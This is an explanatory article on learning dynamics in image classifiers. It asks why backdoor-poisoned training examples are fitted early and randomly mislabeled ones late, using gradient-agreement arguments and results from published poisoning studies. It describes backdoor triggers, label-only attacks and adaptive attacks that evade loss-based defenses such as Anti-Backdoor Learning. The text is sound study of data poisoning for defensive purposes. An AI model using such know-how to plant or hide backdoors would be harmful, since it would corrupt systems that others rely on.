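# Why neural networks learn backdoor examples early and randomly mislabeled examples late

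## Two findings about learning order that seem to conflict

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of classes. Training adjusts the network's many internal values, called parameters, using examples that each consist of a picture and a label. In most large training sets, some of the labels are wrong. The network usually fits the correctly labeled examples first and the mislabeled ones last if the errors are random. But it often fits mislabeled examples before all others when an attacker has planted them with a hidden pattern.

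Suppose a network with parameters $\theta$ gives probability $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ to the label $y$ of picture $x$. The usual measure of its error on that example is the cross-entropy loss, $\ell_\theta(x,y) = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$. The loss is zero when the network gives the label probability 1, about 2.3 when it spreads its probability evenly over ten classes, and higher still when it gives nearly all the probability to another class. The gradient is the direction of parameter change that raises the loss fastest. Gradient descent trains the network by computing the gradient on a small batch of examples, taking a small step in the opposite direction, and repeating with another batch. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch. The loss uses the label in the training set even when that label is wrong, so low loss on a mislabeled example means that the network has fitted the error.

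Researchers who study label errors usually create the errors themselves. They take a well-labeled dataset and replace each label, with some probability $\epsilon$, with a random wrong one. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, define the usual version, symmetric noise, in which a label stays correct with probability $1-\epsilon$ and changes to any particular wrong class with probability $\epsilon/(K-1)$, where $K$ is the number of classes. The draw doesn't depend on the picture. The resulting dataset contains clean examples (unaltered picture, correct label) and randomly mislabeled examples (unaltered picture, random wrong label).

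In backdoor poisoning, an attacker deliberately adds a pattern, the trigger, to some of the training pictures and labels them as one chosen class, the target class. A picture of a frog might get a small checkerboard in one corner and the label "airplane". A network trained on such data classifies ordinary pictures normally but classifies any picture with the checkerboard as an airplane. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that are poisoned, and the attack success rate is the share of triggered test pictures that the trained network assigns to the target class. In most attacks the poisoned examples have wrong labels, but a few "clean-label" attacks add the trigger only to pictures that already belong to the target class, so those labels are correct.

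### Random errors come last

The first finding comes from an early experiment by Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*. Researchers already knew that a large network can fit a training set whose labels are pure noise. Arpit and colleagues asked whether networks learn real data the same way. They used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes such as frog, truck and airplane. The MNIST networks had two layers of 4,096 units, and the CIFAR-10 network was a small convolutional one. In one series of runs, they randomized the labels of between 20% and 80% of the training set and tracked accuracy throughout training on both the training set, including the randomized labels, and held-out pictures.

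On both datasets, held-out accuracy peaked before training accuracy got high. At that point the network had presumably learned the general patterns but not yet the random labels, since it recognized new pictures while still failing on much of its training set. As it later fit the random labels too, its accuracy on new pictures fell.

This evidence is indirect because overall training accuracy combines the clean and mislabeled examples. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, measured the two groups separately. They flipped 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels at random, trained a ResNet-34 (a standard 34-layer network) in the ordinary way, and counted how often it predicted the true class, the wrong label or something else for each group. Early in training, the network contradicted the labels of many mislabeled pictures by predicting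 their true class, and it switched to the wrong labels only later.

Han, Yao and colleagues (2018) used this finding in *Co-teaching*, a training method that treats an example's low loss early in training as a sign that its label is correct.

### Poisoned examples come first

Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) ran the corresponding experiment for backdoors in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*. They made nine poisoned versions of the CIFAR-10 training set, each with a different attack applied to 10% of the pictures (5,000). They trained a WideResNet-16-1, a fairly small convolutional network, on each version without any backdoor defense or data augmentation (such as random crops and flips). Then they plotted the average loss of the poisoned examples and of the clean examples at each epoch.

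In all nine cases, the loss on poisoned examples fell much faster than the loss on clean examples over the first few epochs. It was almost zero after two epochs for all but SIG, FC and LBA. The table lists each attack and the success rate Li and colleagues report for it against an undefended network.

| Attack | Trigger | Attack success rate | Poisoned loss almost zero after two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
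| BadNets | fixed grid pattern | 100% | yes |
| Trojan | watermark computed from a trained network | 100% | yes |
| Blend | random-pixel pattern blended into the picture | 100% | yes |
| Dynamic | a different generated pattern for each picture | 100% | yes |
| CL | grid plus adversarial noise, labels correct | 99.83% | yes |
| DFST | change of image style | 99.76% | yes |
| SIG | faint sinusoidal stripes, labels correct | 99.46% | no |
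| LBA | pattern found by optimization | 99.13% | no |
| FC | pattern found by optimization | 88.52% | no |

Li and colleagues conclude that the stronger the attack, the faster its loss drops. The table offers only thin support for this. The three slow attacks have the lowest success rates, but eight of the nine attacks have success rates within one percentage point of each other, and only FC is clearly weaker. Their experiment with a single attack, BadNets, is a cleaner comparison. They trained at poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, and the poisoned loss fell faster at each higher rate.

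The first finding dates from 2017 and the second from 2021, and both come from image classifiers that were small even then. Later work has mostly confirmed the second. *DLP* (2024) used the same WideResNet-16-1 on CIFAR-10 but measured training accuracy instead of loss. It found higher accuracy on poisoned examples than on clean ones early in training, both for an attack with wrong labels and for one with correct labels. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attacks and defenses, tested three attacks on a different network and found that loss fell faster on poisoned examples in most settings, though not for BadNets. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) treats it as a general rule that networks learn poisoned examples more easily than clean ones.

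### What "learned first" means

The loss curves of Li and colleagues describe groups. For a group $G$ of training examples, the mean loss after $t$ epochs is

$$L_G(t) = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{(x,y) \in G} \ell_{\theta_t}(x,y).$$

A network learns group $G$ before group $H$ if $L_G$ drops below a low cutoff in an earlier epoch than $L_H$ does. Learning order is the order in which the network learns the groups. The reversal is the finding that poisoned examples, though mostly mislabeled, reach low loss before clean ones. The exact cutoff matters a good deal when the loss curves are close together, but hardly at all when one is near zero and the other is still high.

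Learning order can also be measured by when the network first gets each example right. Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, call the change from a wrong prediction to a right one a learning event, where "right" means matching the label in the training set. The time of the first learning event is a different measure from the loss. If a network gives the label a probability of 0.4 and every other class less, its prediction is right, but the loss is still about 0.9.

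A network can also learn an example early and later get it wrong. Toneva and colleagues define a forgetting event as a change from right to wrong, and call an example unforgettable if the network learns it at some point and never gets it wrong again. They found a rank correlation of 0.56 between how late an example is first learned and how often the network forgets it, so the two measures are related but far from interchangeable. When they randomized 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels, the most-forgotten examples were mislabeled ones, and none of the mislabeled examples was unforgettable. By contrast, *Explore the Effect of Data Selection on Poison Efficiency in Backdoor Attacks* (2023) reports that about 62% of poisoned examples were never forgotten. The two experiments had different set-ups, so this comparison is only rough.

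The measures can also rank poisoned and clean examples differently. Wu and colleagues found that, under the Blend attack, the network forgot poisoned examples less often than clean ones when the poisoning rate was high enough and the trigger strong enough, but more often when there were few poisoned examples or the trigger was faint. Anyone who claims that networks learn backdoors "first" therefore needs to specify the measure.

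A group of examples can have a low mean loss even when some of its members have a high loss. Imagine 1,000 poisoned examples, of which 950 have a loss of 0.02 and 50 have a loss of 3. Their mean loss is about 0.17. If every clean example still has a loss of 1.2, the poisoned group has a much lower mean, yet 50 of its members have a higher loss than any clean example. Because losses are never negative, a group with mean loss $m$ can have at most a share $m/c$ of its examples with a loss above $c$. With a mean of 0.05, no more than 5% of the group can have a loss above 1. The near-zero curves of Li and colleagues therefore do show that most of the poisoned examples have a low loss. But 5% of 5,000 pictures is 250, and Li and colleagues say that some attacks, including Trojan and Dynamic, succeed with only 50 or 100.

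Clean examples also vary in how quickly the network learns them. Arpit and colleagues trained a network for one epoch from each of 100 random starting points and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, the network classified many examples correctly almost every time and many others incorrectly almost every time, a much wider spread than with random data. The clean average can therefore fall slowly even if the network fits many clean examples almost at once.

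The overlap between the two groups also changes during training. In one test, Li and colleagues trained normally on a BadNets-poisoned CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs and then selected the 1% of examples with the lowest loss. Only 26% of those were poisoned. That is more than the 10% expected by chance, but by then many clean examples had losses just as low. The reversal holds for group averages in the first few epochs, and it does not imply that the examples with the lowest loss later in training are poisoned.

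### The puzzle

Put side by side, the two findings seem to clash. The clash can be written as a short argument:

1. Networks fit mislabeled examples late.
2. In most backdoor attacks, the poisoned examples are mislabeled.
3. So in most backdoor attacks, networks fit the poisoned examples late.

The loss curves contradict the conclusion that networks learn backdoor examples late. In the 2021 experiment, the loss on poisoned examples was almost zero after two epochs for BadNets, Trojan, Blend and Dynamic. Premise 2, that backdoor examples have wrong labels, is true of these four attacks because the attacker changes the labels. It is false for clean-label attacks such as CL, so an early fit there doesn't conflict with the finding that networks learn mislabeled examples late.

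The remaining premise, premise 1, is broader than its evidence, because Arpit and colleagues and Liu and colleagues drew their wrong labels at random. In *Beyond Synthetic Noise* (2019), Jiang, Huang and colleagues observe that all earlier controlled experiments on label errors used synthetic noise, and they warn that a small change in how the noise is generated can lead to contradictory findings. Human mistakes don't follow the random pattern. When Wei and colleagues paid people to relabel the CIFAR-10 training pictures, the mistakes clustered between similar classes. For instance, people confused trucks and automobiles far more often than other pairs. Networks also memorized these human errors differently from synthetic ones.

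The early experiments support a narrower premise, that networks fit *randomly* mislabeled examples late. This doesn't imply anything about poisoned examples, because the trigger predicts the label of every poisoned example, while no feature of a randomly mislabeled picture helps to predict which wrong label it received.

Limiting the claim about late learning to random label errors removes the contradiction, but it does not explain why networks learn backdoor examples before clean ones. Correct labels are regular too, so the regularity of backdoor labels might only explain why networks learn both kinds of example at about the same speed. An adequate explanation has to account for both the lead over clean examples and the contrast with random errors.

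There are three main candidate explanations for why networks learn backdoor examples early. The first is label consistency, meaning how reliably a feature goes with one label in the training set. The trigger always or nearly always appears with the target class, while the features of ordinary objects predict their class less reliably. The second is gradient coherence, meaning that the gradients of different poisoned examples point in much the same direction, so a step that lowers the loss on one also lowers it on the others. The third is that the trigger is an easy feature, a fixed patch or overlay that a network can learn to detect with far less training than it needs to recognize a frog or a truck.

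## Why randomly mislabeled examples are learned late

The network uses the same parameters for every training example, so a training step that fits one example also changes the loss on the others. Steps that fit other examples do little to lower the loss on a randomly mislabeled one, and many of them raise it.

### What one step does to one example

Let $g_i = \nabla_\theta\, \ell_\theta(x_i, y_i)$ be the gradient of the loss on example $i$. In full-batch gradient descent, every step uses all $n$ training examples. With step size $\eta$, the new parameters are

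$$\theta' = \theta - \frac{\eta}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} g_j.$$

If the step is small, the loss on example $i$ changes by roughly the inner product of $g_i$ with the change in the parameters:

$$\ell_{\theta'}(x_i,y_i) - \ell_\theta(x_i,y_i) \approx -\frac{\eta}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \langle g_i, g_j \rangle.$$

The inner product $\langle g_i, g_j \rangle$ is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when they point in opposing directions. Example $j$ is a supporter of example $i$ if the inner product is positive, because $j$'s part of the step then lowers the loss on $i$, and an opponent if it is negative, because $j$'s part then raises that loss. The term with $j = i$ is $\|g_i\|^2$, which is never negative, so each example contributes to lowering its own loss. But the other $n-1$ terms usually determine whether its loss falls.

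The formula covers only one step, and the gradients change as the network learns. It also ignores curvature, which matters for large steps. With small batches, the sum includes only the examples in the batch.

To see how labels enter, look at the network's last layer, which turns a picture's features $\phi$ (the numbers computed by the earlier layers) into class probabilities $p_c$. For the weights of that layer,

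$$\langle g_i, g_j \rangle = (\phi_i \cdot \phi_j) \sum_{c} \left(p_c^{(i)} - \mathbf{1}[y_i = c]\right)\left(p_c^{(j)} - \mathbf{1}[y_j = c]\right),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[y_i = c]$ is 1 if $c$ is the label of example $i$ and 0 otherwise. The factor $\phi_i \cdot \phi_j$ measures how similar the two pictures look to the network. The sum over classes compares their labels. An untrained network with ten classes gives each class a probability of about 0.1, and the sum is then 0.9 if the labels match and −0.1 if they differ. Similar pictures with the same label therefore support each other, and similar pictures with different labels oppose each other.

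Suppose 100 cat pictures are so similar that the network computes the same features for all of them, scaled so that $\phi_i \cdot \phi_j = 1$. Ninety are labeled "cat", and ten have labels drawn at random from the nine other classes. Each picture labeled "cat" has 90 matching labels (counting its own) and 10 that differ, so its sum is $90 \times 0.9 - 10 \times 0.1 = 80$.

Suppose one of the other ten pictures is labeled "dog". On average, one of the remaining nine mislabeled pictures is also labeled "dog", so about two pictures, including the picture itself, add to its sum. The 90 pictures labeled "cat" and about eight with other wrong labels subtract from it. The sum is $2 \times 0.9 - 98 \times 0.1 = -8$. The first step therefore lowers the loss on the pictures labeled "cat" and *raises* the loss on the mislabeled ones, a tenth as fast.

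This continues until the network's probabilities match the label frequencies, 0.9 for "cat" and about 0.011 for each other class. By then the loss has fallen from 2.3 to about 0.1 on the pictures labeled "cat" and risen from 2.3 to about 4.5 on the mislabeled ones. The gradients of the two groups cancel, so the network can't lower the average loss further using only the features that all 100 pictures share. To fit the wrong labels, it has to learn features that distinguish individual pictures.

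The relative sizes of the gradients have also changed. The term $\|g_i\|^2$ is now about 1.8 for a mislabeled picture and 0.011 for one labeled "cat", a ratio of about 160. So once the network starts to use features specific to individual pictures, the mislabeled pictures cause most of the change.

### Experiments on gradient agreement

Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*, proposed this kind of mechanism as a general explanation of why networks learn common patterns before isolated cases. The hypothesis is that similar examples have similar gradients, which add up to a large update in the directions they share, while gradients specific to one example stay weak.

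To test it, Chatterjee trained a network with one hidden layer of 2,048 units on the 60,000 MNIST digits, in batches of 100 for about 170 epochs. Chatterjee then repeated the training four times, shuffling the labels among a randomly chosen 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the examples. Some shuffled labels are correct by chance, so about 77.5% of the labels in the 25% run were correct.

All five runs eventually fitted every training label. In the runs with mixed labels, the network learned the clean examples at close to the speed of the run without noise. It learned the mislabeled examples more slowly, at close to the speed of the run with fully shuffled labels. It also learned the clean examples more slowly when there were fewer of them, as the one-step formula predicts, because each then had fewer supporters.

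Chatterjee then used the gradients to estimate how much the clean and mislabeled examples each contributed to the fall in loss at each step. With 25% and 50% noise, the clean examples contributed more at first and the mislabeled ones more later. This crossover disappeared when Chatterjee assigned the names "clean" and "mislabeled" to examples at random, so group size alone doesn't explain it. With 75% noise, the mislabeled examples contributed more throughout because there were so many of them. The estimates used only 400 examples and 600 of the network's weights. Chatterjee also compared the groups per example over the first ten steps and called the difference "somewhat significant but not overwhelmingly so".

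In a stronger test, Chatterjee interfered with the mechanism during training by clipping, for each parameter, the most extreme values among the 100 gradients in a batch. This weakens changes to the parameter that come from only one or two examples and mostly preserves those that many examples share. With at least the two highest and two lowest values clipped, training accuracy never rose above the share of correct labels. Chatterjee and Zielinski repeated the test in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) and found that clipping slowed the fitting of random labels much more than the fitting of real ones.

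The clipping result fits the hypothesis, but gradient size could also explain it. Mislabeled examples have the largest gradients late in training, as in the cat example, so a rule that clips large values will clip them whether or not they have supporters. Heavy clipping also made training unstable.

Chatterjee and Zielinski also put a number on agreement. In the notation used here, it is

$$\frac{\sum_{i,j} \langle g_i, g_j \rangle}{\sum_i \|g_i\|^2},$$

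the total of all the terms in the one-step formula divided by the terms in which an example affects only itself. They read it as the number of examples, itself included, that each example "helps" in one step. For the 100 cat pictures at the start of training the ratio is about 79. If all 100 labels were random draws from the ten classes, it would be 1 on average.

The ratio, measured on 50,000 examples, peaked at about 40 when ResNet-50 (a 50-layer network) was trained on ImageNet (a large collection of labeled photographs). When every photograph was replaced with random pixels, the ratio usually stayed below 5. In another network, AlexNet, it reached 40 even on random pixels, although it stayed near 1 in the first layer. The average over a whole network can therefore hide what happens in the layers that do the memorizing. These experiments used random pictures rather than random labels,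 so they apply to label noise only by analogy.

Gradient agreement also helps explain why networks learn some clean examples earlier than others. Chatterjee and Zielinski split ImageNet into examples that ResNet-50 reliably learned early and examples that it reliably learned late. Gradient agreement was clearly higher among the early examples.

### A proof for a linear classifier

Liu and colleagues proved that a much simpler model than a neural network also learns the true classes first and the wrong labels later. Their data have two classes, $y^* = +1$ and $y^* = -1$, and each input is

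$$x = y^*(v - \sigma z),$$

where $v$ is a direction of length 1 that separates the classes, $z$ is random noise in $p$ dimensions and $\sigma$ is a small constant. Although $\sigma$ is small, the noise has so many dimensions that it makes up most of each input. With probability $\Delta$, a coin flip replaces the label, so a share of about $\Delta/2$ of the labels is wrong. The classifier is a weight vector $\theta$ that predicts class $+1$ when $\theta \cdot x$ is positive. Gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss moves $\theta$ in the direction

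$$-\nabla L(\theta) = \frac{1}{2n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(y_i - \tanh(\theta \cdot x_i)\right) x_i,$$

where $y_i$ is the label in the training set. The bracket is the gap between the label and the classifier's output, and it sets how strongly example $i$ pulls on $\theta$.

The proof has three steps.

1. **The majority sets the direction.** At the start the outputs are small, so every gap has a size of about 1 and the sum is close to the average of $y_i x_i$. Each clean example adds $v$ to this average and each mislabeled one subtracts it, which leaves $(1 - \Delta/2) - \Delta/2 = 1 - \Delta$ times $v$. The noise parts point in unrelated directions and mostly average out. Liu and colleagues show that the cosine between the update and $v$ stays at or above 1/6 throughout the early phase, whereas a random direction in so many dimensions would have a cosine near zero. By the end of this phase,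 the classifier gives the *true* class for over 99.99% of the mislabeled examples, up from about half.

2. **The clean examples lose their pull.** As the outputs come to agree with the true classes, the gaps shrink on clean examples and grow on mislabeled ones. The average squared gap falls by more than 0.05 for the clean group and rises by more than 0.05 for the mislabeled group.

3. **The classifier memorizes.** The proof assumes that the number of dimensions is a little below the number of examples, with $p/n$ between $1 - \Delta/2$ and 1. In that range there is almost certainly some $\theta$ that fits every label, including the wrong ones, and gradient descent eventually reaches a classifier that does so.

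The result holds with probability approaching 1 as $n$ and $p$ grow, if $\sigma$ is small enough. It depends on most labels being correct and on all clean examples sharing the direction $v$, which a linear classifier can use from the first step.

Deep networks resemble this model only in part. Baek, Kolter and Raghunathan (2024), in *Why Is SAM Robust to Label Noise?*, split each example's gradient into a factor for how wrong the output is, which corresponds to the gap above, and a factor for how the output depends on the parameters. In a linear model the second factor is just the input and never changes, but in a deep network it changes throughout training. Baek and colleagues boosted only the first factor for low-loss examples, so that clean examples would keep a strong influence on training for longer. This worked in their linear model but made little difference in a ResNet-18 trained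 on CIFAR-10 with 30% noise. So the shrinking gap on clean examples is a real effect, but it may matter less in deep networks than the proof suggests.

### How the losses separate and close again

Feng and Tu (2021), in *Phases of learning dynamics in artificial neural networks*, measured the conflict between the two groups in a real network. They trained a small network with two hidden layers of 50 units on 4,000 MNIST digits, some with random labels, in batches of 25. During training they computed the average gradient of the clean examples, $g_c$, the average gradient of the mislabeled ones, $g_w$, and the cosine of the angle between them:

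$$R_{cw} = \frac{g_c \cdot g_w}{\|g_c\|\,\|g_w\|}.$$

They found four phases, with roughly these boundaries in the run they describe in detail:

| Phase | Epochs | Gradients of the two groups | Training error |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–10 | cosine negative, clean gradient much stronger | falls on clean examples, rises slightly on mislabeled ones |
| II | 10–70 | cosine near −1, about equal strength | flat on both |
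| III | 70–200 | cosine positive | falls to zero on both |
| IV | after 200 | cosine negative again, both gradients weaker | stays near zero on both |

Phases I and II closely match the cat example. At first the clean gradient is so much stronger that each step slightly raises the loss on the mislabeled examples. Then the two gradients almost cancel, and training stalls for about 60 epochs. Progress resumes when the updates start to lower both losses, as the positive cosine in phase III indicates. The single-step formula can't predict when this will happen, because the timing depends on which features the network has built by then.

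Feng and Tu also tracked the losses of individual examples with half the labels randomized. At the start of training, clean and mislabeled examples had the same distribution of losses. In phase I the clean losses fell and the mislabeled losses rose slightly, and in phase II the gap was widest, with two separate peaks. The mislabeled losses fell toward the clean ones in phase III, and by phase IV both distributions were near zero and indistinguishable. A low loss is therefore good evidence of a correct label during only part of training, which matters for early stopping and other methods that rely on clean examples being learned first.

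The test error reached its lowest point at about the same time whatever the share of random labels, but the network took longer to fit all the labels when more were random. When more than about 85% of the labels were random, the early dip in test error almost vanished because the clean examples had little influence on the average gradient.

### A case where wrong labels come first

If mislabeled examples are learned late because they lack supporters, the order should change when clean examples lack supporters too. *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence* (Liu and Lu, 2026) reports such a case in networks trained on modular arithmetic, mainly addition modulo 113. The network receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and has to give the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. Liu and Lu used half of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and replaced the answer with a random wrong one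 in a chosen share $\alpha$ of the training pairs.

The networks had one hidden layer of 17 to 4,097 units and trained on the full training set at every step. In the first couple of hundred epochs, accuracy on the noisy labels rose before accuracy on the clean ones. This happened both in small networks that couldn't fit all the data and in large ones that could, and with four optimizers (rules for turning gradients into parameter changes). The lead was modest, and larger when there was less noise.

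Liu and Lu explain this with the one-step formula applied to groups. Write $G_c$ and $G_n$ for the summed gradients of the clean and noisy examples, and $N_c$ and $N_n$ for their numbers. Up to the step size, the average fall in loss per example is

$$s_c = \frac{\|G_c\|^2 + \langle G_c, G_n \rangle}{N_c}, \qquad s_n = \frac{\|G_n\|^2 + \langle G_c, G_n \rangle}{N_n}.$$

They found that $\langle G_c, G_n \rangle$ was negative at the start of training, so the groups were in conflict, but both $s_c$ and $s_n$ were positive. They argue that the noisy group gets a larger push per example because it is smaller.

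This explanation is incomplete because it includes no values for $s_c$ and $s_n$, and a small group size alone doesn't produce the effect. The conflict term is the same negative number in both formulas, so dividing it by the smaller group size makes it more negative for the noisy examples. The ten mislabeled cats are also a small group, and their loss goes up. For $s_n$ to exceed $s_c$ despite the conflict, $\|G_n\|^2/N_n$ must be larger than $\|G_c\|^2/N_c$, which means the clean examples must reinforce one another unusually little.

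In modular addition, wrong labels initially match slightly more of the similar training examples than correct labels do. The network receives each number as a separate symbol, with nothing to show that 5 is next to 6, so before training, $3+5$ resembles only pairs that share one of its inputs, such as $3+6$ or $4+5$. None of these neighbors has the same correct answer as $3+5$. Each training pair has about 112 such neighbors in the training set. A correct label matches none of the correctly labeled neighbors and matches mislabeled ones only by chance, which gives $\alpha$ matches on average, or 0.3 at 30% noise. A random wrong label matches about one neighbor. The difference, $1 - \alpha$, is largest when there is little noise, which fits the pattern that Liu and Lu observed. This count can't fully explain their results, because it predicts almost no conflict between the groups at the first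 step, where Liu and Lu measured some.

Their evidence from images is much weaker. They trained a three-layer network on MNIST, again with full batches, and compared its accuracy on each group. They counted a noisy example as correct when the network predicted the wrong label assigned to it.

| Share of noisy labels | Epoch | Accuracy on noisy labels | Accuracy on clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
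| 5% | 1 | 10.87% | 2.86% |
| 5% | 2 | 6.47% | 46.29% |
| 20% | 1 | 10.75% | 2.89% |
| 20% | 2 | 5.71% | 48.09% |

A network that had learned none of the wrong labels would score about the same. If it gives the true class for 2.86% of all pictures, mislabeled ones included, and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other nine digits, it will match a random wrong label $97.14\%/9 \approx 10.8\%$ of the time. The same calculation for the second epoch gives about 6.0% and 5.8%, also close to the reported figures. The clean accuracy still needs explaining, because it was far below the 10% expected from guessing. With full batches, an epoch is a single step, and Chatterjee and Zielinski note that the first few steps often just correct a poor starting point, in a direction shared by all examples, even random ones.

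This objection doesn't apply to modular addition, where a network that had learned no wrong labels would match fewer than 1% of them, and the larger networks later fit them all. Liu and Lu suggest that full-batch training strengthens the effect because every step pushes the network toward the same wrong labels, while small batches contain different ones from step to step. Full batches don't seem to be enough by themselves, though. When Chatterjee switched the MNIST experiment to full batches, the pattern of the network's performance on new digits stayed much the same.

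The clean answers in modular addition follow an exact rule, which the networks eventually learn. Even with 80% of the labels wrong, Liu and Lu could recover the rule almost perfectly from a trained network by keeping only the strongest repeating pattern in each hidden unit's weights. But the rule gives the clean examples no advantage at the start, because an untrained network doesn't represent pairs with the same answer similarly. Cat pictures have an early advantage because their representations are similar even when the network has barely begun to learn.

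Networks therefore learn clean examples first only when those examples share structure that the network can use early. The one-step formula depends only on how inputs resemble one another and whether their labels agree, not on whether the labels are true. Networks learn randomly mislabeled examples late on ordinary pictures because the wrong labels rarely agree with the labels of similar pictures.

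## First explanation: one trigger always paired with one label

Every training picture with a checkerboard is labeled "airplane", even if it shows a frog. A network can therefore fit all the poisoned pictures by learning that a checkerboard means airplane, but no single rule fits the randomly mislabeled pictures.

The clean pictures don't contradict the checkerboard rule either, because none of them has a checkerboard. The thousands of clean frogs labeled "frog" do conflict with the label of each poisoned frog, but the network can fit both groups by treating pictures with a checkerboard as an exception. For a randomly mislabeled cat, it would have to base the exception on details of that one picture.

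Label consistency puts a number on this. For a feature $f$ and a label $y$, it is

$$c(f, y) = \frac{\text{number of training examples with feature } f \text{ and label } y}{\text{number of training examples with feature } f}.$$

The checkerboard has a consistency of 1 with "airplane". A green background might have a consistency of 0.3 with "frog", because deer and horses also appear against grass.

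Label consistency depends on which features are counted. In a correctly labeled dataset, the feature "contains a cat" also has a consistency of 1 with the label "cat". If networks could detect cats from the first step, this explanation would not predict that they learn poisoned pictures before clean ones. It predicts this only if networks begin with simpler features, such as colors and textures, that several classes share. Label consistency can therefore explain why networks learn poisoned examples before randomly mislabeled ones, but explaining why they learn poisoned examples before clean ones also requires the third explanation, that the trigger is an easy feature.

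### Four kinds of wrong label

Suppose a network has so far learned only the features that all cats share. As in the earlier example of 100 cats, its probabilities settle at the label frequencies, so a cat with label $y$ has a loss of $-\log c(\text{cat}, y)$.

If 10% of the cats have random wrong labels, each wrong class has a consistency of about 0.011, and the loss on a mislabeled cat is 4.5. If the same 10% are all labeled "dog", the consistency is 0.1 and the loss is 2.3, the same as before training. At a 40% error rate, the loss is 3.1 for random errors but only 0.9 for flips to "dog", close to the 0.5 for correctly labeled cats. Networks should therefore learn flips between two fixed classes late, but earlier than random errors, and the gap between the flips and the clean examples should shrink as the flips become more common.

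Labeling errors that depend on the image can have almost any level of consistency. Suppose annotators label 70% of the pickup trucks in a dataset "automobile". Once a network can tell pickups from other trucks, "automobile" is the better guess for a pickup, with a loss of 0.4 against 1.2 for "truck". Under this explanation, the network should fit the wrong labels before the correct ones.

| Kind of corruption | Feature that best predicts the wrong label | Consistency with that label | Predicted time |
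|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random errors, 10% | the object's class | 0.011 | last |
| Flips from one class to another, 10% | the object's class | 0.1 | late |
| Errors that depend on the picture | a type of picture within the class | from near 0 to near 1 | late to early |
| Trigger with a fixed label | the trigger | 1 | early |

The evidence is strong only for triggers with a fixed label and for uniform random errors, which networks learned late in several experiments on ordinary pictures. Wei and colleagues found a difference between human and synthetic errors. This fits the idea that the kind of error matters, but it doesn't establish the order in the table.

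### Poisoned pictures with correct labels

Li and colleagues and *DLP* both report that networks also fit the poisoned examples in clean-label attacks early. These examples have correct labels, so if learning time depended on whether a label is true, networks would learn them as they learn clean examples.

Label consistency predicts this, because the trigger goes with one label whether or not that label is true. It doesn't explain why SIG was slower than CL, the other clean-label attack that Li and colleagues tested. Both triggers have a consistency of 1, so the difference has to come from something else, such as the faintness of SIG's stripes.

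### Backdoors made by changing labels alone

The opposite case is an attack that changes labels and leaves every picture untouched. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) studied one such attack, called FLIP. It selects pictures and wrong labels so that training on them affects a network much as training on triggered pictures would. With 3% of the CIFAR-10 labels changed, the trained network classified 99.7% of triggered truck pictures as "deer", although it had never seen the trigger during training.

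The training set contains a backdoor but no trigger, so the network can't learn a rule like the checkerboard one. The changed labels look much like flips between two classes. In the version that targets dogs, nearly all of the 1,500 changed labels turn "dog" into "cat", so about 28% of the 5,000 dogs are mislabeled as cats. A network that relied only on features shared by all dogs would have a loss of about 1.3 on the flipped dogs and 0.3 on the rest. The explanation therefore predicts that the network learns the flipped examples later than the clean ones.

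Dey and Islam measured the loss on every training example after 200 epochs, but didn't track learning order. They compared flipped and clean examples using AUROC, here the probability that a randomly chosen flipped example has a higher loss than a randomly chosen clean one. It was 0.893 for flips from "truck" to "deer" and 0.757 for flips from "dog" to "cat", where 0.5 would mean no difference. So the flipped examples still tended to have higher loss at the end of training, as ordinary label errors do.

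The losses of the changed and clean examples overlapped a good deal, so a filter that used high loss to catch 90% of the changed examples, including the flipped dogs, would also discard 29,393 clean pictures. The results come from one dataset and one kind of network, and loss at the end of training is only indirect evidence about the beginning. Still, they suggest that examples can create a working backdoor without being easy to fit. To be easy to fit, they probably also need a visible trigger or some other feature that reliably goes with their label.

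### Triggers that appear with several labels

A more direct test would put the same trigger on pictures with random labels. With ten classes, each label would appear with the trigger only about a tenth of the time, so the network should no longer learn the poisoned examples early. They might still differ from ordinary random errors, because the network could learn that the trigger makes the label unpredictable and spread its probability evenly, which gives a loss of 2.3. The loss would then stay near 2.3 until the network memorized individual pictures, whereas the loss on ordinary mislabeled cats first rises well above that.

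Some attacks come fairly close to this test. To make the backdoor harder to detect, the attacker adds the trigger to some extra pictures, called cover examples, but keeps their correct labels. The trigger is then paired with the target class only part of the time. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) tested several of these attacks alongside ordinary ones.

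One of the defenses they tried was Anti-Backdoor Learning, which Li and colleagues based on their loss curves. It collects the examples with the lowest loss early in training, then trains the network to unlearn them. It should work only if the network learns the poisoned examples first, so the attack success rate after unlearning is a rough, indirect measure of learning order. The table gives averages over three runs on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs. The consistency values are calculated from the numbers of poisoned and cover examples.

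| Attack | Consistency of trigger with target class | Success left on CIFAR-10 | Success left on GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1 | 7.7% | 12.6% |
| Blend | 1 | 6.9% | 14.6% |
| Trojan | 1 | 3.3% | 6.5% |
| CL | 1 | 13.8% | not tested |
| SIG | 1 | 29.0% | 57.5% |
| Dynamic | 1 | 95.8% | 68.5% |
| ISSBA | 1 | 99.6% | not tested |
| TaCT | about 0.5 | 99.0% | 68.5% |
| Adap-Patch | about 0.5 | 99.9% | 74.7% |
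| Adap-Blend | about 0.33 | 95.1% | 83.9% |
| WaNet | about 0.33 | 22.1% | 89.4% |

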